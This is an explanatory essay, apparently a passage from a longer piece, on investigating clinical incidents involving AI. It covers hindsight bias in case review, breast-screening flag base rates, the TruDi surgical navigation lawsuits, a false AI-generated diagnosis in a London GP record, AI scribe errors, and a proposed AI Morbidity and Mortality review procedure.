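| No interval cancer | 4,990 | 94,810 | 99,800 |
| All women | 5,050 | 94,950 | 100,000 |

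Only 60 of the 5,050 flags (1.2%) concern a missed cancer. A flag raises the probability of an interval cancer sixfold, from 0.2% to 1.2%, but a radiologist who had received these flags during ordinary work would have seen about 84 of them for each interval cancer.

A reviewer who starts from one woman's cancer sees only the first row of the table. If she is one of the 60 women the software flagged in that row, "the AI would have caught it" is true provided the service would have recalled every flagged woman, including 4,990 without an interval cancer. The five services in Kelly and colleagues' study recalled 4.0% of women, so recalling everyone flagged could more than double the number of recalls. Reviewers of the red alerts in Kenya faced the same base-rate problem.

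Real figures can be very close to the invented ones. HealthManagement's *DL risk scores flag interval cancers in breast screening* reports on a model that estimates a woman's three-year risk of cancer. Recalling the 5% of women with the highest scores would have included 14.5% of those with interval cancers. According to RSNA, the study covered 134,217 women, 524 of whom had an interval cancer, so about 76 of some 6,700 recalled women, or 1.1%, would have had one.

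To detect the cancer, a radiologist would also have had to decide that the mark needed investigation. If the Norwegian proportions held in the invented service, about 47 of the 60 marks would lie on the tumour, and only 12 or 13 would coincide with a sign that reviewers considered significant. Further tests would then have had to find a tumour that might still have been tiny, and earlier treatment would have had to change the outcome.

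Trials are better than replays for estimating how many interval cancers AI prevents, because they include all these steps. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Interval cancers occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 without it. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Screening with AI detected a larger share of all cancers, 80.5% against 73.8%.

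The benefit of a flag also depends on what the service does next. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes a trial in which AI identified women at high risk after a negative mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than fivefold lower among those who then had an MRI. A second look at the same mammogram might have achieved much less.

### Judging identical care by its outcome

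The essay *Hindsight bias* describes how psychologists demonstrated the bias in the 1970s. Students read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814 and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. The psychologists gave four of the five groups of students a different outcome each as the true one.

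*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; reprint of a 1975 paper) reports that people who were told an outcome judged it more likely, even when what they were told was false. Being told also changed which details they considered relevant. Likewise, a reviewer who knows that a patient had sepsis may find a pulse of 118 more relevant than it seemed at the bedside. In two further experiments, people still gave estimates that were too high when asked to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, or to estimate what others without that knowledge would say.

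Physicians make the same mistake when they judge care. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) gave 112 anaesthetists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong. Each case had two versions that differed only in whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Each reviewer saw only one version of a case and did not know the study's purpose. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

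Recent experiments give similar results. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in Rotterdam scored diagnostic decisions out of ten. The average score was 6.26 when the last sentence of the case reported a good outcome and 5.25 when it reported a bad one. A score of 5 or below counted as insufficient, so the reported outcome could determine whether a trainee passed.

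Knowing the outcome may bias reviewers less when the care was clearly good. In *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, 191 acute-care physicians gave lower ratings after a bad outcome in three of four cases. The exception was a headache case in which the researchers had designed the care to be excellent. This is only one case, but it suggests that hindsight most distorts reviews of borderline decisions, which are the ones reviewers most often have to settle.

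### Countermeasures

The most direct countermeasure is to keep the outcome from the reviewers and mix the case with others that ended well. *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005) tested this on 231 interval cancers from Norway. Six radiologists reviewed the earlier mammograms in both blinded reviews and informed ones, where they knew about the cancer. For the blinded reviews, the researchers mixed the images with those of 373 healthy women and 117 women whose cancers screening had found.

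| Review | Interval cancers judged missed |
|---|---|
| Blinded, one radiologist | 46 (19.9%) |
| Blinded, two radiologists together | 54 (23.4%) |
| Informed, one radiologist | 83 (35.9%) |
| Informed, group consensus | 78 (33.8%) |

When reviewers knew about the cancer, they individually identified 37 more supposed mistakes in the same images. Group discussion removed only five of them. The definition of "missed" mattered even more. When at least four radiologists had to give a suspicion score of 2 or more out of 5, 39 cancers counted as missed, but raising the minimum score to 4 reduced the count to three.

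Blinding doesn't fully recreate the original conditions. Nearly half the women in the blinded sets had cancer, compared with about one in a hundred at a normal screening session, so the radiologists had reason to be more suspicious than usual. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers*, a review, describes a stricter method, which is to mix the old images into routine screening work. The healthy women's images are the controls. If reviewers also call a third of those suspicious, their verdict on the missed cancers is much weaker evidence.

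Informed review is still useful because radiologists learn what an early cancer looked like by comparing it with the later image. A Norwegian trial, *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, therefore used blinded review first and informed review second. Five radiologists read the images blinded, and if all five judged a case normal, the researchers classified it as a true negative. This settled 53 of 110 cases before the diagnosis could influence anyone. The radiologists then discussed the other 57 with all the information available.

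Reviewers can also look for opinions recorded before the outcome. In Norway, two radiologists independently score every mammogram. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, compared those scores with the results of a later informed review. At least one of the original radiologists had marked the image as suspicious in 21% of the interval cancers that the reviewers classed as missed, compared with 8% of those they classed as true negatives. The informed reviewers were therefore detecting something real. But in the other 79% of cancers classed as missed, neither radiologist had marked the image as suspicious.

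Telling reviewers to consider only what was known at the time takes less work than removing later information from the file, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Fischhoff found that such instructions didn't work. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who already knew an outcome lowered their average estimate of its probability from 58.9% to 49.2% when asked to judge as if in foresight. That reduction was about as large as the usual bias, but they may just have known that they ought to give a lower number. Even if the average correction is the right size, a reviewer may have corrected the wrong cases. Removing the later information is therefore safer than asking reviewers to ignore it.

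### Replaying a case step by step

A hospital stay involves many decisions, unlike the reading of a single mammogram. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) describes ClinTraj, an audit method that replays a whole case in stages. The researchers divided 300 cases into 1,298 checkpoints, usually one for each day with new results. At each checkpoint, an AI system received only the evidence available by then and its own earlier decisions, and had to choose tests, treatment and whether to send the patient home. It never saw the clinicians' opinions or plans. If the timing of a result was uncertain, the researchers released it on the latest plausible day, so that any mistake would delay information rather than reveal it too early.

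A language model then rated every decision for clinical validity and, separately, for potential harm. It knew the patient's final diagnosis, which helps to expose risks that were easy to overlook but invites hindsight bias. Chen and colleagues gave it four rules to limit the bias:

- judge each decision on the evidence available at its checkpoint;
- accept any clinically defensible alternative;
- do not penalise a system for missing the diagnosis before the evidence supports it;
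- rate potential harm as moderate or severe only if there is a credible consequence for this patient, and not just a disagreement about the diagnosis.

Because the model's ratings of harm were unreliable, three people with clinical training also rated each decision in a sample of 300 complete replays, and senior physicians settled the widest disagreements. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how often a system that reached an acceptable final diagnosis had made at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm.

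| Cases | Average checkpoints | Acceptable diagnoses with a potentially harmful step | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 heart patients at a Chinese teaching hospital | 4.8 | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| 96 heart patients at an American centre | 5.8 | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| 108 teaching cases from several specialties | 2.7 | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

The most common fault in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action, and the second most common was settling on a diagnosis too early. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of its replays of these cases, but 35.2% of those acceptable replays included a potentially harmful step. A hospital that reviewed only cases with a wrong final diagnosis would miss all of these harmful steps.

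The three rates are not a sound basis for ranking the hospitals. A case counts if it has at least one bad step, so longer cases are more likely to count, and the rates rise with the number of checkpoints. The systems also differed, because data rules prohibited using the strongest models on the American records.

The replays also measured only potential harm, because no patient received any of this care, and the American sample included only people who had survived without intensive care. The replays couldn't show the result of a test that the real clinicians never ordered, so a system that asked for a better test got no better information. Clinicians also disagreed about what was dangerous. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate was 0.16, not far above the 0 expected by chance. The language model called 50.0% of decisions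 potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% by the human standard.

The audit also did not test whether its rules against hindsight work. The human raters knew the final diagnosis too, and no group rated the same decisions without knowing it. Given the Norwegian results, a blinded group might well have found fewer harmful steps.

ClinTraj audits AI systems, and nobody rated the decisions of the clinicians who treated the patients, so the 55.2% figure can't show whether the software was more or less dangerous than ordinary care. Incident reviewers could still release evidence in stages, as ClinTraj does, to judge a clinician's decisions, ideally with raters who don't know how the case ended.

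Chen and colleagues also tested how the system responded to correction after 150 first errors. Telling it only to reconsider resolved 24.8% of them, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But only 39.6% of the explained corrections led to a safe course over the next two checkpoints. The others often failed because a new problem appeared. Human teams may respond differently, but a reviewer who writes that correcting one missed step would have kept a patient safe is also assuming that the care that followed would have been safe.

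### What mock jurors decide

If the software ran at the time and its output log is presented in court, people without medical training may have to judge a radiologist who disagreed with a correct flag. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* describes an experiment that tested how 1,334 American adults would make that judgment. Each participant read about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer, and the researchers varied what the case said about AI.

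The brain bleed results come from AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a summary by a company that sells radiology software, and from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025).

| Information about the AI | Participants who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| It missed the bleed too | 50.0% |
| It missed the bleed too; 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | About 33% |
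| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed; half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of the case. For the missed cancer, the share of verdicts against the radiologist was 63.5% when the AI had also missed it and 78.7% when the AI had flagged it. Disclosing the AI's error rates changed the verdicts, and when the AI's flag was correct, it removed the whole penalty for disagreeing with the AI.

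The false-alarm rate disclosed to jurors was 50%, far lower than in the invented screening service, where almost 99% of flags did not concern a missed cancer. Jurors might be more lenient still if they heard a figure like that, though the experiment didn't test this. An error rate explains why a sensible radiologist might dismiss a flag, but it doesn't show whether this bleed was visible on this scan. A blinded reading by other radiologists, with control scans, would be better evidence of that.

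A follow-up experiment with 282 participants varied the radiologist's routine. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the case, in which a patient suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that AI had flagged. When the radiologist looked at the scan only once, after the flag, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the share was 52.9% when the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the flag, close to the 56.3% when no AI was involved.

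Participants in both experiments read a short summary, while a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the case, so the percentages may not apply in court. Reading each scan twice also takes time that a busy department may not have. But if the radiologist saves the first reading before the flag appears, incident reviewers have an opinion that neither the software nor the outcome could have influenced.

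## Two incidents with incomplete records, and a proposed review procedure

Penda could look up the advice its software had produced, and the breast-screening researchers could run their software on stored images. Reviewers often have less evidence. Some of the most useful evidence was missing or not publicly available after two strokes during sinus treatment in Texas, and after a London patient's record listed illnesses he didn't have.

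### The TruDi navigation system

Sinus surgery takes place close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. Many surgeons use a navigation system that shows an instrument's position on a scan of the patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to its TruDi navigation system, which it had sold for about three years.

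In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* compared the reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had received before and after the change. Before the change, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Afterwards, it received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, which described injuries to at least ten people by November 2025. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery. In most of the injuries, TruDi had allegedly given the surgeon the wrong location for an instrument.

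Reports rose from fewer than three a year (eight in three years) to about 25 a year (100 in about four years). But Reuters doesn't say how many operations were done in either period. If surgeons had also come to use TruDi nine times as often, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed. The FDA also sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and nobody has confirmed the TruDi reports.

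Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. That is fair, since the FDA warns that such reports cannot establish blame on their own. The company also said there was "no credible evidence" that TruDi or its AI had caused any injury. This is less reassuring, because there would be little evidence of a navigation error if nobody had stored what the screen showed.

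### Two strokes and three possible causes

Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). In this operation, the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi misdirected the surgeon, Marc Dean, and that damage to a carotid artery led to a clot and a stroke. Donna Fernihough, who also sued, had a stroke in May 2023 on the day Dean performed a sinuplasty on her with TruDi. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases.

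Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology, and that Dean had warned the company of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning, because a court order keeps the supporting documents confidential. Dean received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent between 2014 and 2024, and his lawyer said he could not comment on the cases. Reviewers would want records to compare with Dean's account, since he had a financial tie to the company and a personal interest in how others judged the operations. The two strokes involved the same surgeon, procedure and product, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the three.

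Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to make Acclarent answer questions and hand over documents so that she could distinguish between three possible explanations. *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024) lists them as negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, and a defect in the navigation system, particularly in its AI.

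Ralph already had a sworn statement from Dean and testimony from the monitoring company, but her lawyer told the court that they settled nothing. Dean's records indicated that he did not know he was near the artery, and the monitoring equipment had apparently worked properly. The trial court granted her request to question Acclarent, but the appeals court overturned the order because she had not shown that the benefit outweighed the burden. The judges did not decide whether TruDi was defective. Ralph then had two weeks left to sue. She did sue, and in January 2025 her lawyers were still asking a court to make Dean hand over evidence.

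### Where the AI fits into TruDi

Acclarent's 2023 application to the FDA for TruDi's third version, which the consultancy Innolitics has transcribed, explains how the system locates an instrument. A pad near the patient produces a magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip. The software calculates the tip's position from that current and draws it on a scan that staff have aligned with the patient's head. A tracker on the forehead corrects for movement. The second version worked the same way, and its average error in simulated use was 1.1 mm.

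According to the Acclarent post that Reuters quotes, the machine learning identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points that the surgeon chooses. If that description is accurate, an AI fault would most naturally produce a mislabelled structure or a path too close to an artery. Most of the injury reports instead concern the position of the instrument, which comes from magnetic tracking. This makes an AI fault less likely but doesn't rule it out, since a public summary can leave out technical detail, and Ralph's lawyers understood the AI to be involved in showing the surgeon's position.

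Other software changes can also move the tip on the screen. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) concerns a fault in version 2.3.1 that displayed the tips of certain curettes, which are scraping instruments, in the wrong place. This could lead to a leak of spinal fluid or damage to the base of the skull. Acclarent told hospitals to stop using these curettes with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and doesn't mention AI. The recall does not explain the two strokes, which followed balloon procedures, but it makes the comparison before and after 2021 harder to interpret because AI was not the only thing that changed.

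Reviewers with full access could test each explanation against a different record.

| Possible explanation | Record that would help |
|---|---|
| The system calculated the tip's position wrongly | Stored positions, compared with video from the surgeon's camera |
| The scan was out of line with the patient's head | Alignment data, and any checks against known landmarks |
| The AI mislabelled the anatomy or drew an unsafe path | Saved labels and path, laid over the original scan |
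| The screen was right, but the instrument went too far | Stored positions close to the artery; the surgeon's account |
| The nerve monitoring missed a warning or nobody passed it on | The monitor's trace; interviews with the team |

For these two operations, the most important of those records may not exist. The company's comparison of the second and third versions lists archiving patient data as "Not supported" in the second and as a new function in the third. The FDA cleared the third version in July 2023, after both operations. The older system may still have kept technical files that the lawyers have since obtained, and the application doesn't specify what the new archive contains. The displayed positions matter because a scan after the operation can show where the artery tore but not where the screen showed the balloon. Storing them would not have been difficult. TruDi updates the tip's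 location ten times a second, so an hour of surgery produces 36,000 positions, which would fit on an ordinary memory stick.

### What American device reports leave out

The reports about TruDi come from MAUDE, the FDA's database of problems with medical devices. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to it, and clinicians and patients may do so. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023 and counted how often basic facts were missing.

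| Missing fact | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The 73% may be too high, because the study's counts (610 of 943 reports) give 65%. The gap between AI devices and others is large either way, but it could partly reflect which products people report on. Two products, a laboratory system for identifying microbes and a home glucose meter, account for the vast majority of the AI reports. Glucose meter owners may give less detail than hospitals, and some did not answer the manufacturer's follow-up questions.

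To attribute a death to the AI, reviewers must establish that the device caused the death, and then that the AI was the part at fault. The sample contained only two reports classified as deaths, both of glucose-meter users, and neither establishes that the meter caused the death. In one, the woman's husband reported no sign that the meter was involved, and in the other, the family said the death was unrelated.

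More recent counts are larger but no easier to interpret. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. This percentage doesn't measure how often AI was at fault, because a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place can't tell whether a sensor or a program caused the error, and may mention neither in the report.

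The totals also depend on which devices researchers include. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found only 489 adverse events, across 36 devices. The international review *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that such searches are laborious partly because the naming system for devices has no codes for AI. The reviewers therefore had to screen reports by hand. They also tried automatic language processing, but it wasn't accurate enough.

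Near misses are probably the largest gap. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16% described actual harm and 4% described near misses. Definitions vary, but the Department of Veterans Affairs considered near misses much more common than harmful events, so a database with four times as many harmful events as near misses almost certainly lacks most of the near misses.

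A manufacturer can sometimes fill the gaps from its own data. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 and found that the device had missed only one rhythm. It attributed some of the others to data display problems and, in its reports to the FDA, to "user confusion". It declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each. If Medtronic is right, the AI failed far less often than the reports claimed, but nobody outside the company can check.

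### A false medical history in London

The London incident did much less harm and is publicly documented in more detail. A healthy man in his mid-20s who had never had diabetes received a letter inviting him to diabetic eye screening, an annual check for people with the disease. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to a summary by Annie, a program that Anima Health sells to general practices. Annie suggests summaries and codes for incoming documents from hospitals and elsewhere.

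| Stage | What happened | How anyone knows |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Probably a hospital document about severe tonsillitis | The dates match; no published account describes the document |
| AI draft | Annie produced a summary with chest pain, likely angina, type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses | The patient's record, which Nolan saw |
| Human edit | A medical summariser noticed the mistake and began a corrected version | An NHS representative's account |
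| Saved version | The summariser became distracted and saved the original | The same account |
| Consequence | The patient received the screening invitation | The letter; its link to the summary is presumed |
| Discovery | A nurse doing a routine blood test the next day questioned the diabetes | The patient's account |

The representative, Matthew Noble, called this a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a person must review every document before filing it. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" if the software produces completely inaccurate summaries. Anima Health did not answer Nolan's questions, so the public account does not include the vendor's explanation of why the summary was wrong.

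Noble's account may well be true, but the saved text alone can't confirm it, because the patient's record would look the same if the summariser had approved the draft without reading it. A corrected version that nobody saved may have left no trace unless Annie stores unfinished edits, so reviewers would need to ask Anima whether it does. They would also need to look for records of when the summariser opened the draft, typed in it and pressed save. The remedy depends on which account is right. If a correction was lost, the save screen needs improving, but if the summariser routinely approves drafts unread, they may have too many documents to process.

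Reviewers would also ask who was supposed to check the summary. Annie is registered in Britain as a low-risk medical device, and Nolan reports that a clinician must review the output of such tools before it enters a patient's record. The practice's account mentions only a medical summariser, and practices often give that job to administrative staff. It is unclear whether a clinician looked at this summary before the nurse did.

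The draft gave the document's source as "Health Hospital", at "456 Care Road" in "Health City", with a postcode that doesn't exist. These details read like a made-up example. The model may have invented the address along with everything else, it may have copied an example from its own instructions, or a sample document may have got into the system. The stored input would show which of these happened, and each would need a different repair. If a sample document was the cause, patients at other practices might have the same false summary.

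The practice also needs evidence before it describes the error as a one-off. It could search its records for "Health City" and compare a few hundred filed summaries with the documents they came from. This patient was young and knew his own history, but a false entry about angina might look reasonable to everyone who read it in the record of a 75-year-old who already had heart disease.

### Errors in AI-written visit notes

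Many clinicians now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note, and these can introduce the same kind of error. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, found that scribes had got the names of drugs and illnesses wrong and that patients had spotted mistakes their GPs had missed. AInauten's *Doctors' AI scribes get names of drugs and diagnoses wrong* describes a woman whose summary wrongly stated that she had demyelination, a form of nerve damage associated with multiple sclerosis.

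The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* points out that a busy doctor who glances at such a note before signing it has no obvious reason to question it, because it is fluent and plausible. The patient is then the last check, but many patients never read their notes.

These cases show that the errors happen but not how often, because patients who found nothing wrong had no reason to contact a watchdog. Observers who followed emergency physicians found that doctors' own notes aren't a perfect standard either.

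An incident reviewer would want to compare the disputed note with what people said in the room. Reviewers can usually check a summary of a hospital document against the original because the document still exists. For a scribe's note, the only complete source is the recording or its transcript, and clinics don't routinely keep transcripts. If the clinic has deleted both, reviewers have the note and the doctor's and patient's memories. They may be able to show from the woman's other records that "demyelination" is false. But they couldn't tell whether the program misheard a word, the doctor mentioned the condition as something to rule out, or the program made it up. Keeping recordings also creates a privacy risk, because a leaked recording exposes far more than a note does. A clinic could limit that risk by deleting recordings after a fixed period, but suspend deletion for any patient who disputes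 a note.

### Why a rerun may give a different answer

If nobody stored the original output, reviewers might try to recreate it by giving the software the same document again. This works for a fixed rule, and it worked for the mammograms, but it is much less reliable for a language model. Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Morbidity and Mortality* that vendors often control clinical AI systems, which change frequently and can be difficult to reproduce. They add that failures can depend on factors such as hidden instructions, settings and source data.

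The most obvious problem is identifying which version of the model was in use. A vendor may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, and may later withdraw the old model.

Hidden instructions are text that a vendor adds to every request and that users normally don't see. Mui and colleagues published the hidden instructions they used for a set of test cases. They told the models to name any missing information that a recommendation depended on. In one case, a doctor asked about a refill of methotrexate, an arthritis drug that patients take weekly and that can kill them if they take it daily. The outside records didn't give a frequency, and the patient's bottle was labelled for daily use. The model recommended daily tablets. It had a safety instruction and didn't follow it, but someone who saw only the doctor's request would conclude that it had none.

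Even the same model with the same instructions can give different answers, because of random sampling. A language model writes a piece of a word at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next piece, and the software usually picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. A setting called temperature, *T*, changes how often less probable pieces are picked, by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "tonsillitis" a probability of 90% and "angina" 10%. At a temperature of 1 it writes "angina" one time in ten. At 0.5 the chance falls to 0.01 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 1.2%, and at 2 it rises to 25%. The vendor usually chooses the temperature, and a clinic may not know what it is. Always taking the most probable piece removes most of the variation, but small rounding differences between computers can still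 change the choice when two pieces are almost equally probable.

A clean rerun is therefore weak evidence that the original output was a rare error. If a program invents a diagnosis in one of every 200 runs on a certain document, the probability that 20 reruns all avoid the error is 0.995²⁰, or 90%. Reviewers would need about 600 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Yet a practice that processed 100 such documents a day would file a false diagnosis every other day, on average, if nobody caught the errors. A rerun that reproduces the error is much more informative.

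The source data may also have changed. After the London incident, the patient's record contained a false diagnosis of diabetes. If a summarising program also reads the existing record, a rerun could pick up that diagnosis and appear to confirm that the original document mentioned it. To prevent this, reviewers would have to restore the record as it stood before the incident. It is far easier to store each output when the software produces it, together with the input, software version, instructions and settings.

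### AI Morbidity and Mortality

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where colleagues discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. Mui and colleagues propose a version for clinical AI, which they call AI Morbidity and Mortality. It covers harm and near misses, including cases where the AI's contribution is only plausible, and cases where clinicians used a consumer chatbot that their hospital hadn't approved. It has five steps:

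1. Somebody detects an error, a near miss or an unsafe way of working, through a report, an audit or routine monitoring.
2. A clinician fills in a standard intake form.
3. The organisation preserves the evidence, including the input, the output, the version, the screen design and any logs.
4. A group with clinical, technical and safety expertise reconstructs and classifies the event.
5. The group assigns a corrective action to a named owner, with a deadline and a follow-up plan.

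The intake form covers only things clinicians are likely to know, so they can complete it without carrying out a technical investigation. The London practice could have filled it in like this.

| Intake field | London case |
|---|---|
| Case title | False diabetes and angina in a filed summary |
| Report source | Patient and nurse, after a mistaken invitation |
| Setting | General practice, incoming documents |
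| AI tool or model | Annie; model and version unknown |
| User role | Medical summariser |
| Clinical context | Man in his mid-20s, recent hospital visit for tonsillitis |
| Prompt or input | Unknown, presumably the hospital's document |
| Model output | Summary with false symptoms, diagnoses, drugs and hospital address |
| Expected safe output | Accurate summary of the tonsillitis, or a warning that the document was unreadable |
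| Observed failure | False summary entered the patient's record |
| Potential harm | Unnecessary tests or drugs; misleading history in an emergency |
| Supporting literature | The hospital's own record of the visit |

The form has no field for what the user did with the output, although Mui and colleagues include "action taken" in their description of the minimum intake. In the London incident, that field would record the summariser's correction and the mistaken save. A practice using the form as printed could fully describe Annie's mistake to investigators without explaining how it got into the record.

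Investigators then establish what they can about the technology and its management: who owned the tool, whether staff were using it as approved, which version and settings were active, where its data came from, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. If they can't find the logs or the version, they continue the review and record the missing evidence as a separate finding with a corrective action. This rule is sensible because organisations with the worst records would otherwise have the fewest findings against them.

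### Classifying the London case

The group classifies every event in four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed a weakness, the mechanism is how the AI or the work around it produced the risk, the clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the remedy. For example, a patient's companion plays down the symptoms (trigger), the software gives this reassurance too much weight (mechanism), and it rates the case as less urgent than it is (clinical pathway). The hospital then tests the software against reassuring remarks and adds a rule for escalating such cases (corrective action).

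London is harder to classify because two things went wrong. Reviewers could reasonably fill in the four parts in either of these ways.

| Part | Starting from the draft | Starting from the save |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A document that the software perhaps couldn't read | A distraction while the summariser was correcting a draft |
| Mechanism | The model invented clinical information | The software allowed the uncorrected draft into the record |
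| Clinical pathway | False diagnoses on file; mistaken screening invitation | The same |
| Corrective action | Reject any summary whose hospital isn't on an official list | Discard the first draft once somebody edits it |

Mui and colleagues warn against choosing between blaming the AI and blaming the clinician, and want reviewers to trace the risk through the whole sequence. A good review of the London case would adopt the corrective actions in both columns. Either action might have stopped this summary, but they protect against different future errors. A lookup would catch "Health Hospital" but not a false diagnosis attributed to a real hospital. Discarding the first draft would help only if someone had noticed a mistake. Telling summarisers to concentrate would be the weakest remedy, as it was for the nurse at UCSF.

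The practice would also have to correct the record, remove the patient from the screening list and check whether the false diagnoses had reached anyone else. The classification has no separate place for these repairs, which matter more to this patient than preventing a recurrence.

A general practice may struggle to assemble the review group. Mui and colleagues want the group to be independent of the AI's developers and vendor, to report to a safety committee, and to have authority over corrective actions, including those the vendor must carry out. A large hospital could arrange most of this within its existing committees, but a practice with a few doctors would probably need a regional body to do it. That body could also more easily find out whether other practices had received the same kind of summary.

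### How the test fell short

Mui and colleagues tried the classification on five cases, which they made by giving language models short patient descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 produced four of the faulty answers and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the fifth. One case was the methotrexate refill. In the other four, the models recommended an antibiotic that interacts dangerously with the blood thinner warfarin, left out the dose of a child's antibiotic, renewed a contraceptive pill containing oestrogen for a woman who had had a blood clot, and failed to recommend extra steroids around an operation for a patient who had taken them for years. Two clinicians independently classified each case in all four parts and agreed on all 20 classifications.

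The two raters agreed perfectly, whereas the physicians reviewing Penda's visits often disagreed. This may be partly because both raters helped write the framework, so they already shared an understanding of its terms. The published classifications are also long passages of free text rather than choices from a list, and the paper doesn't explain how different two passages had to be to count as a disagreement. If one rater wrote "dose-calculation failure" and the other wrote "omitted the child's weight", a generous reader would count that as agreement.

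The sample is also very small. The 20 classifications come from five cases, and the four parts of each case are closely related. Two raters who agree completely on only 55% of cases would still agree completely on all five about one time in 20. The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of complete agreement as low as about 55%, even before allowing for the choice of raters.

The choice of cases matters more than their number. Each case had a complete input, a complete output and a single error that published guidance clearly identified. No clinician acted on the advice, and there were no missing logs, conflicting accounts or vendors who declined to answer. Mui and colleagues conclude that reviewers can identify failures and assign remedies even without audit logs. The cases don't test this properly, because the raters had the exact text that a real reviewer would need the logs to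 recover. They also didn't have to decide how much a person and a program had each contributed, which is the hardest part of the London case and the whole dispute in the Texas case.

Mui and colleagues accept that the framework needs testing across reviewers, institutions and tools. A more demanding trial would give outside reviewers real incidents with incomplete files, and later check how many corrective actions had been carried out and whether the same failures had returned.

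### A new procedure or better records

Another proposal starts from the methods that hospitals already have. Macrae (2026), as summarised by Johnston and colleagues, argues that examining the technology alone cannot explain harm involving AI. An inquiry has to combine clinical, technical, managerial and regulatory evidence with the experience of the people involved, and should treat the clinicians and the software as one system that perceives and decides together. On this view, the summariser and Annie produced the summary together, and reviewers should ask why the pair could file something that the summariser alone would have rejected. They would also look at why the practice bought the tool, how many documents each summariser handled, and what the regulator required of a low-risk device.

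Johnston and colleagues agree with Macrae and think the revised London Protocol can already support such an inquiry. Reviewers would still follow the patient's path through care, but would concentrate on how the AI, the staff and their surroundings worked together at each point. Johnston and colleagues add only the new duties on logs and access. Their proposal is a short letter with no worked case or test.

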